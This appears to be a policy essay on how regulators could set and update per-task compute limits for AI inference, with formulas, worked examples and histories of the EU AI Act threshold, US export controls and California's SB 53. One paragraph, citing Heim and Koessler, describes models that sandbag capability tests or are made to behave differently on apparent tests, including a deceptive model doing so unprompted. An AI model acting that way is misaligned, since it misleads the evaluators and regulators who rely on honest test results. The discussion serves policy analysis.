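Unlike an ordinary average, a geometric mean gives the same limit however often the regulator updates it. Suppose the compute needed for one of two tasks halves in the first year, and the compute needed for the other halves in the second. Over two years both have halved, so the limit should halve. Yearly updates by the ordinary average would multiply the limit by 0.75 twice, leaving it at 0.56 of its original value.

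If the limit exists to catch dangerous capabilities, missing the task that fell 30-fold is a serious failure, so using the fastest fall seems safer. But it can lower the limit too far, partly because of measurement error. If the FLOP needed for each of 20 tasks fell threefold, and each measured fall is typically off by a factor of two, the largest measured fall will be about 11-fold. The limit can also fall too far if the regulator picks the fastest fall anew each year. If one task falls 30-fold and then twofold, and another does the reverse, both have fallen 60-fold after two years, but the limit has fallen 900-fold. The regulator can avoid this second problem by measuring every fall from the original date.

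An index also depends on which tasks it includes. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models saved the most output tokens on short hacking tasks. On a log scale, the saving was more than six times as large as on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, though the two tests covered different models. They found no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. An index built from mathematics and general knowledge would therefore have barely moved while hacking took fewer tokens. A regulator could give hacking more weight, but would first have to decide that it is the main danger.

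### Replacing reference tasks

Once the smallest model on sale can solve a task in a short answer, the task's measured compute stops falling, so the index falls more slowly. If one of three tasks has reached this point and compute for the other two falls ninefold, the limit falls only 4.3-fold.

The regulator therefore has to retire easy tasks and add harder ones. It can link the old and new sets the way statistical offices link price indices when goods disappear from shops. The regulator measures both sets on the day of the change, uses the old set to determine the limit up to that day, and uses the new set to calculate changes from then on.

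The age of the new tasks affects how fast the limit falls. If the regulator replaces the whole set every year with tasks that models have only just learned to do, the index measures only first-year falls. At 15× a year, the limit falls 225-fold in two years, while the compute needed for any particular task falls 45-fold (15 × 3). After three years the limit is 25 times too low for the original tasks. The regulator can avoid this by always keeping equal numbers of tasks in their first, second and third year. The limit then falls about 5.1-fold a year, or 135-fold in three years, which matches the fall for a single task over its first three years.

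Collecting the data would be affordable. With 20 tasks, ten systems, four budgets and five attempts at each, an update takes 4,000 runs. This costs $40,000 at $10 per run, the average AISI paid for its short hacking tasks, or $340,000 at $85 per run, the cost of a full network attack. Getting the model sizes would be harder, because the regulator would need legal power to demand them unless it relied on open models.

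Closely related ideas appear in the literature. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, and suggest that a measure based on a "nominal basket of benchmarks" could become the GDP per capita of AI performance. But they advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, because there is no agreed way to measure it. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government use a single capability index, ideally one with some private benchmarks, to adjust its proposed rules on how companies allocate compute.

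### A limit that follows the frontier

If the purpose is to watch the most advanced uses of AI, the regulator can tie the limit to the heaviest tasks of the moment:

limit = chosen fraction × compute of the largest recent task

Heim and Koessler mention a training threshold of this kind, set at the compute of the largest model or a tenth of that. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models such thresholds would cover. In the median of 1,000 runs of their forecasting model, 165 models exceed the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. A threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a nearly constant 14 to 16 new models a year, or about 60 over four years.

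The rule's main advantage is a steady caseload, but this may not hold for inference. Few companies can afford a training run near the record, and they do one at a time, whereas a company that can afford one task near the inference record may be able to afford thousands.

A single task can also distort the limit. If someone runs a wasteful job that uses 100 times as much compute as the previous record, the limit rises 100-fold for everyone. A limit based on the median of the 100 largest tasks would be harder to manipulate.

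Another version sets the limit at a percentile of use, an idea that goes back to Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. The regulator would cover, for example, the heaviest 1% of tasks. This requires data on all tasks, and the number of light tasks affects the result. With a million tasks a day, the rule covers 10,000. If customers add another million trivial requests, it covers 20,000, and the limit falls although the heavy tasks have not changed. A limit based on a share of total compute would be more stable, because trivial requests add little to the total. It could be set so that the tasks above it account for a tenth of all inference FLOP.

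Every version of the formula stops restricting old capabilities as the limit rises. Suppose the largest recent task used 10^20 FLOP and the limit is a tenth of that, 10^19. If the limit grows 12× a year, the lower of the growth rates derived from Ord's figures, it reaches 1.4 × 10^21 after two years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a dangerous task that needed 10^19 FLOP at the start needs 1.1 × 10^18 after the same two years. The limit is then about 1,300 times too high for that task, compared with nine times if the regulator had left it unchanged.

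That is acceptable if the regulator examined the old capability when it was new and dealt with it then. But the danger remains after the limit changes, and more people can afford the task each year.

### A limit anchored to a test

A regulator who worries about a particular capability can test for it directly:

limit = least compute at which any available model passes the test ÷ safety margin

The rule needs no assumed rate and no history of measurements. It does need results at several compute budgets, because the lowest passing budget is what counts. Suppose a regulator has a hacking test with a pass mark of 50% and tries three systems, with these success rates per attempt:

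| System | 10^16 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| C | 30% | 45% | 50% |

At 10^18 FLOP, all three pass, and C looks weakest. B passes at 10^17 FLOP. But the attacker can see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't, so two short attempts with C, using 2 × 10^16 FLOP in total, have a 51% chance of at least one success. With a tenfold margin, the limit should be 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A regulator who tested only at the highest budget would have set it at 10^17 FLOP, 50 times too high.

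Real models also respond differently to many short attempts than to one long one. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total number of tokens into ten separate attempts and counted a success if any of them was right. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath. The regulator therefore has to test both methods, with enough runs to trust the result. Estimating a success rate of about 80% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 64 runs at each setting.

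*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2026) calls for similar tests for a different reason. Developers often evaluate a model at one inference budget and later deploy it with a larger one, so the safety assessment no longer describes what users have. The paper proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select per call, and that evaluators test dangerous capabilities up to that budget. Others could check the declaration using signed technical specifications and audit logs.

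Those tests would measure a model's maximum capability, but the anchored limit depends on the least compute the model needs to do something dangerous. Evaluators could use one set of runs at several budgets for both purposes, provided they include small budgets. The declared maximum applies to each call, so it would not itself cap compute per task. An agent that makes 300 calls with up to 32,000 reasoning tokens each can use almost ten million tokens.

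Caparelli Piochi acknowledges two gaps that also matter for the limit. Providers can declare and enforce a budget only where they control the hardware, so open models would need a statement in their documentation instead. A distilled model can also inherit a dangerous ability without needing a large inference budget. An anchored limit would account for such a model only after someone had tested it.

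The safety margin has to cover progress until the next update, as well as any method that attackers find and testers don't:

safety margin = (efficiency rate)^(years until the next update takes effect) × allowance for better methods

At a rate of 3× per year, over one year and with an allowance of three, the margin is 3 × 3 = 9. For a capability in its first year, the rate is 15× and the margin is 15 × 3 = 45. Heim and Koessler suggest that training thresholds include a buffer of about a factor of ten for future improvements made after pre-training.

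The size of the allowance depends on which actor the regulator is considering. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers are moving from asking what a model can do to asking what an actor with given resources can do with it in a given time. The allowance should be larger if the actor is a state agency with a year to prepare than if it is a lone hacker with a weekend.

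An anchored limit might be based on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. Its minimum budget of 30 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^18 FLOP for a model with 50 billion active parameters that processes every token afresh. A tenfold margin below that gives a limit of 3 × 10^17 FLOP, only three times the compute of the ordinary bug fix described at the start.

Until a model passes the test, the rule gives no limit, and the regulator knows only that the required compute exceeds the largest budget tried. If the test is a poor stand-in for the real danger, the limit will be precise but wrong.

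### The four rules applied to one task

In an example that compares the formulas, a dangerous task initially needs 10^19 FLOP, and the regulator sets the first limit at 10^18, a tenfold margin. The required compute falls 15-fold in the first year and threefold in each later year. The index contains tasks of different ages, the heaviest uses grow 12-fold a year, and the results of the anchored test take a year to take effect.

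| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the task needs | 6.7 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^17 | 7.4 × 10^16 |
| Fixed limit | 10^18, missed | 10^18, missed | 10^18, missed |
| Scheduled cut of 3× | 3.3 × 10^17, covered | 1.1 × 10^17, covered | 3.7 × 10^16, covered |
| Index of reference tasks | 1.9 × 10^17, covered | 3.8 × 10^16, covered | 7.4 × 10^15, covered |
| Limit following the frontier | 1.2 × 10^19, missed | 1.4 × 10^20, missed | 1.7 × 10^21, missed |
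| Limit anchored to a test | 10^18, missed | 6.7 × 10^16, covered | 2.2 × 10^16, covered |

The scheduled cut does well here only because the margin offsets the first-year error. The anchored limit misses the task for part of that year, when the capability is new and a warning would be most useful. A margin of 45 instead of ten would have closed that gap, but it would also have covered far more harmless work from the first day.

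### Delays, sudden jumps and hidden methods

A regulator has to get access to a new model, test it and publish the new figure. If that takes six months, the limit is 1.7 times too high when efficiency improves 3× a year and 3.9 times too high when it improves 15× a year. A limit that follows the frontier ends up too low instead, by a factor of 2.3 if the delay is four months and the heaviest uses grow 12× a year. Public data on training runs already lag by some months, as Kumar and Manning note, and no comparable database exists for individual tasks.

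An annual update may also come just before a big drop in required compute. A regulator could retest whenever an important model comes out, but new methods can improve old models too. Goemans and colleagues cite recursive self-aggregation, a technique that let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters match much larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The technique uses more inference, so it may not have lowered the total compute needed, but it shows that a model's test results can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Once someone publishes such a technique, anyone with the weights can use it.

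Barnett also considers it possible, though more speculative, that a new approach to AI could bring a larger jump, reducing compute needs so much that training thresholds become obsolete. An index based on past progress would not predict such a jump.

Businesses may ask for a cap on how far the limit can fall in a year. If the cap is fivefold and the compute needed for a task drops 30-fold overnight, the limit is still six times too high after the first annual cut and 1.2 times too high after the second, even with no further efficiency gains.

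Any rule based on measured efficiency also gives companies a reason to hide efficiency gains. Suppose the best public system passes the regulator's test with 10^17 FLOP, and a tenfold margin puts the limit at 10^16. A company has a private method that passes with 10^16, and its everyday tasks use 5 × 10^15, which is below the limit. The company can keep those tasks exempt from the duties by keeping the method secret, because revealing it would lower the limit to 10^15.

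Heim and Koessler describe several ways to manipulate capability tests. A company can choose favourable evaluations or build a model that does badly on the tests and well elsewhere. It can also have the model "sandbag", or underperform on purpose, and a deceptive model might do this without being told to. A company could keep an anchored limit too high just by making the model reason at unnecessary length on anything that looks like a test. If test questions leaked, models would pass with too little compute and the limit would fall too far.

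Private test questions help with both problems. Testing open models helps too, because their developers cannot control the test. But companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing detailed efficiency data could reveal a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition. A regulator could receive the data in confidence and publish only the resulting limit, although competitors would still infer from a sudden tenfold cut that someone had found a better method.

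Companies have no reason to hide anything under a scheduled cut, since their results don't affect it, but a limit that follows the frontier encourages them to inflate their compute.

### How fast the limit has to fall

Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper bound on how quickly a threshold may need to fall, because the harm a given capability can do also depends on defences, the number and skill of malicious actors, and how well society copes with attacks. All the rules that lower the limit hold this harm constant.

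Suppose companies fix their software so well that, at constant efficiency, the compute needed for an equally harmful attack doubles each year. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.5 a year, so over two years the limit has to fall by a factor of 2.25 instead of 9. If defences tripled the compute needed each year, the limit could stay the same, and if they quadrupled it, the limit could rise.

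The limit might have to fall faster than the efficiency rate. Heim and Koessler say that AI might help attackers more than defenders and that malicious actors might become more numerous. If society became more vulnerable, an attack of the same severity would take less compute each year even without efficiency gains. Adaptation is also a better reason to slow the later cuts than the first one, because required compute seems to fall fastest in the first year after a capability appears, while replacing old software or training hospital staff takes years.

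Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. Experience may show that the models it covers are harmless. Better algorithms also let smaller organisations achieve more with the same compute, so a regulator who keeps lowering the threshold to cover a fixed capability will burden start-ups and universities. They call this a regulatory dilemma, since the same progress is a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Cheaper chips let more people reach a given number of FLOP but don't change what those FLOP can do, so a regulator who raises the threshold because chips are cheaper saves work but accepts more risk.

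### Where indexing ends

Even a perfectly measured limit stops being useful once it falls to the level of everyday work. The time this takes is:

years = log(required compute ÷ (safety margin × everyday use)) ÷ log(efficiency rate × yearly growth of everyday use)

In the earlier example, the dangerous task initially needed 100 times the compute of the heaviest ordinary use. The limit falls to the level of ordinary use after 1.9 years without a margin, or 0.9 years with a tenfold margin. If ordinary use did not grow, these times would be 4.2 and 2.1 years. A larger margin protects against delay and hidden methods, but it makes the limit reach ordinary use sooner.

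A limit also stops working when a dangerous task can run on a machine that nobody monitors. Barnett argues that if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Inference reaches that point much sooner than training. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of just a few, and considers inference much harder to restrain than training. Barnett also lists continued algorithmic progress among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse.

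According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a small cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. If it ran inference at a tenth of that speed, it would perform 10^20 FLOP in about 17 hours. That is as much compute as it took to generate the billion output tokens of Anthropic's second cryptography project, assuming the model had 50 billion active parameters. The cluster's owner would still need a model capable of the work.

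A rough lower bound for an enforceable limit follows from the same arithmetic:

lowest enforceable limit ≈ speed of the largest unmonitored machine × time a user is willing to wait

Suppose a home graphics card sustains 10^13 FLOP/s while running a model that fits in its memory. In a month it performs 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so its owner could exceed a limit of 10^18 FLOP without any cloud provider noticing. The regulator can still lower the legal limit, but this will affect only people who use monitored hardware. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor and control inference, basing the ratings on large commercial providers and treating models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage.

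Some dangerous tasks may stay above that bound for a while. Barnett points out that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, only large clusters that are already monitored may be able to produce them. A task that needs 10^21 FLOP would take the home card more than three years. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the same card could do it in a month after 3.3 years of progress, or after 1.8 years at 8× a year.

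## Who updates the number, and how past thresholds were updated

Whichever formula a regulator chooses, someone has to decide when to apply it and when to overrule it. No government has set a per-task limit, but several have had to revise other limits on computing.

### Three procedures

In a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues compare three ways to revise the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

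| Procedure | How the figure changes | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic adjustment | A formula ties it to the largest models, for example a tenth of the largest known training run | Keeps up with growing models without a new decision | Can miss gains in efficiency and makes planning harder for developers |
| Review at set intervals | Officials consult companies and experts once or twice a year | Leaves time to examine evidence of risk and the regulator's workload | Can be too slow for a sudden advance, and companies can time their projects around it |
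| Continuous assessment | A standing expert body changes it when the evidence calls for it | Allows a quick response and builds expertise | Needs many skilled staff, and companies may face new duties at short notice |

Companies can try to influence all three by choosing what to disclose and when.

Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent body, which can follow changes in the relationship between compute and capability that a periodic committee might miss. Its staff also get better at the work, and foreign regulators have a regular partner, which makes it harder for companies to exploit differences between countries. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add an emergency procedure for breakthroughs, or a minimum period between changes to give companies some stability.

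The study's summary differs in emphasis, recommending reviews twice a year, with monitoring in between and the option of an extra review. The two versions are compatible if the standing body monitors continuously but normally changes the number only twice a year. This schedule suits training, because a run takes two to six months and its developer needs to know the rules beforehand. A person starting a one-hour task needs much less notice, so a regulator could change a per-task limit more often.

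Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they expect it to rise, and they recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP immediately. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold reviewed every six months has to allow for about a doubling. Compute for the heaviest inference tasks has grown faster, by 12 to 17 times a year on Ord's figures. A per-task limit with the same purpose would have to allow for 3.5- to 4-fold growth between reviews.

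Erben and colleagues expect abilities that first appear in the largest models to reach smaller ones later. They advise regulators to respond with other tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower figure would also cover many old models. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission can designate an individual model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold.

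A per-task limit has no obvious equivalent to the Commission's designation of models. A model stays in use for months after the Commission designates it, but a task may be over within an hour. A regulator could designate a particular model, or a type of task such as attacking a network, but the duties would no longer depend on the compute used.

Erben and colleagues leave out inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model, because it is used downstream and their threshold applies to developers. They accept that a measure combining training and inference compute could be useful in some contexts. Their comparison of update procedures also applies to a per-task limit. Their advice against lowering the number is harder to apply, because it assumes that the threshold tracks the most advanced models and that the law has a second way to cover other models.

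### Hooker's objection and the reply

In a 2024 essay on the limitations of compute thresholds, Hooker calls existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, so a fixed number is a poor guide to which future models will be dangerous.

Erben and colleagues answer five of Hooker's objections:

| Objection | Reply |
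|---|---|
| Small models often outperform larger ones | The Commission can designate small models individually |
| Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis | A threshold that covers the top 10 to 20 models has a stated rationale |
| The rules don't explain how to count low-precision arithmetic or new designs | Regulators can estimate compute from the hardware used, whatever the design |
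| Data quality and better methods matter as well as compute | Adjustments to the threshold should reflect such improvements |
| A fixed number soon becomes obsolete | An expert body should assess it continuously |

The second reply is the most convincing, because anyone can count how many models a threshold covers and check whether it works as intended. The first and fourth replies are hard to reconcile. If better data lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, an adjustment that reflects this would have to lower the threshold, which the first reply treats as unnecessary. The study could resolve this by letting the two trends offset each other, so that efficiency gains only slow the threshold's rise. That works for a limit that follows the most advanced models, but a limit meant to catch one dangerous capability has no rising trend to offset.

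The last reply depends on there being an institution that really does change the number, and the EU has had trouble with that.

### The EU threshold since 2023

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons but sets no date for an amendment. By contrast, the Commission must review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year, according to answers published by the European Commission (2025).

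The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative process. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Even an uncontested change therefore takes at least three months after the Commission's decision.

Most of the known pressure has been for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption that their models are risky. The European Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, where they are represented. The Commission's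 official list of Board meetings shows none that month, and the next was on 24 October.

Workload is the other argument for raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their lowest bound was 25 models and their highest was 2,007. They thought the threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. If it takes three people two months to assess a model, the unit can assess 72 a year, which would be more than enough for 25 models but far too few for 2,007.

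In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press reports of an internal note. Two months later, the Commission had not committed to an update. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that experts and EU governments had called for an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

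Official sources since then show no change to the threshold, although the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. As Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows the law as it stood on 27 July, with amended passages marked. The threshold there is still 10^25 and is not marked as amended. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists no change to the threshold among its milestones.

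The old threshold was still in place when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The EU also has a standing group of independent experts, but its members started only in June 2026. At their November meeting, they discussed model evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That account doesn't mention any work on the threshold.

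The EU's lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023, so the number is about three years old. If they had also set a per-task limit then, and required compute had fallen threefold a year, the limit would now be 27 times too high for a fixed task. A task that needed ten times the limit in December 2023 would have dropped below it around January 2026, a month before the review appeared on the Commission's list of priorities.

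The delay has probably done less harm to the training threshold, because a threshold that should have been raised covers too many models rather than too few.

### American limits on exported computers

The United States has more experience revising such numbers. In the 1990s it required a licence to export fast computers to many countries. It measured the computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the limit for military buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. From August 2000 the same limit applied to civilian buyers in those countries.

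| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Increase | Time since the previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | | |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3× | 45 months |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9× | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2× | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× | 5 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× | 12 months |

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, or about 2.1× a year, but the increases were uneven. There were none for almost four years after the first announcement, then five within 30 months. The main trigger was commercial pressure, as chips for ordinary computers kept getting faster and manufacturers complained that the rules covered standard products that foreign buyers could easily get elsewhere.

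Congress slowed some of the changes. Exporters had to notify the government before they shipped a computer above a certain speed, and Congress had given itself 180 days to review any increase in that threshold. The increase announced in July 1999 therefore didn't apply to the notification rule until January 2000. In the meantime, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old threshold. Congress later shortened the review period to 60 days.

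A per-task limit could not remain effective if it went unchanged for 45 months, as in the first gap. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute a task requires falls about 60-fold in that time, so even a task that initially needed 50 times the limit would end up below it. The later pace of changes, one every five to seven months, would have been adequate, because the compute needed falls by less than a factor of two between changes, or by up to about five for a capability in its first year.

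Frequent changes did not make the controls effective. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the system could not stop a buyer from linking many slower, uncontrolled machines into one that exceeded the limit. (Splitting a large AI task into many small ones would evade a per-task limit in the same way.) In 2002 it criticised the government for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS without properly analysing what military work the newly uncontrolled computers could do. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006, partly because MTOPS suited modern designs badly.

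American officials have also tightened a limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded set figures for both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia responded with a version of its A100 chip that had slower links. Officials took about a year to close this visible gap, dropping the criterion for links in October 2023. Over the same period, the compute needed for a new capability might fall 15-fold, and there might be no new product to alert the regulator.

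### A control tied to the best open model

In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that required, among other things, a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, since there is little point in controlling the export of a model when a better one is freely available.

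The release of a stronger open model could thus change the threshold without requiring an official review. But this provision had no effect at first, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which was still below the fixed figure.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. The rule had lasted four months, and it was withdrawn because a new administration had taken office.

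A per-task version would lift the duties from any task that an open model could do equally well. If the lag were the four to seven months that AISI found in hacking, the duties would apply to a new capability for only about half a year. A company could also free its own customers from the duties by releasing a strong open model.

### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires the state's Department of Technology to review it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must assess recent developments and recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how hard the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

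The trigger is a calendar date, which avoids the problem with the EU's "when necessary". But the department can only recommend changes. The legislature has to pass a new law, and most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. A change recommended at the start of 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028, and the next one from January 2029. By then, the figure being replaced would rest on evidence at least two years old.

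A task that needs ten times the compute allowed by a per-task limit falls below that limit in about two years. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have allowed faster updates by letting a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027.

| Case | What triggered a change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| EU training threshold | Open-ended duty to keep up with the state of the art | No change in about three years |
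| American computer exports | Faster commercial products | 5 to 45 months between changes |
| American chip exports to China | A product designed around the rule | 12 months |
| American control of model weights | Release of a better open model | Withdrawn after four months |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly review, then a new law | About a year after each recommendation |

### Whether a yearly review is enough

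*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) recommends reviewing compute thresholds at least once a year. Whether that is often enough for a per-task limit depends on how old the evidence behind the limit is when a new limit replaces it. That age is the interval between reviews plus the time a new limit takes to come into force. The table shows how many times too high a limit becomes over that period if it was exactly right when the regulator collected the evidence.

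| Age of the evidence | Efficiency improves 3× a year | Efficiency improves 8× a year | New capability (15× in the first year, then 3×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 18 months | 5.2 | 23 | 26 |
| 24 months | 9 | 64 | 45 |

With a tenfold safety margin, the regulator can tolerate an error of up to a factor of 10. If each new figure took effect at once, a yearly review would be enough when efficiency improves 3× a year and just enough at 8×, but for a new capability the margin would run out after about ten months. If each new figure takes six months to come into force, a yearly review is enough only at 3×. The regulator would need a review every seven months at 8×, and every four months for a new capability.

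Yearly reviews would also be too slow for a limit meant to track the heaviest uses of AI. If the compute used by the largest task grows 12-fold a year, a limit set at a tenth of that compute will be less than a hundredth of what the largest task uses by the next review.

A review every four months is close to the continuous assessment that Erben and colleagues prefer. It would need staff who run tests all year and a shorter legal process than those in Europe and California. For example, the legislature could let the expert body publish a new figure itself, within set bounds.

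The EU case suggests that the law should also specify what happens if nobody decides whether to update the figure. Article 51(3) leaves the old figure in force. A law could instead lower a per-task limit on a schedule unless the expert body publishes reasons for a different figure. Companies that wanted a higher limit would then have to persuade the body to act, whereas under the EU's rule they would benefit from delay.
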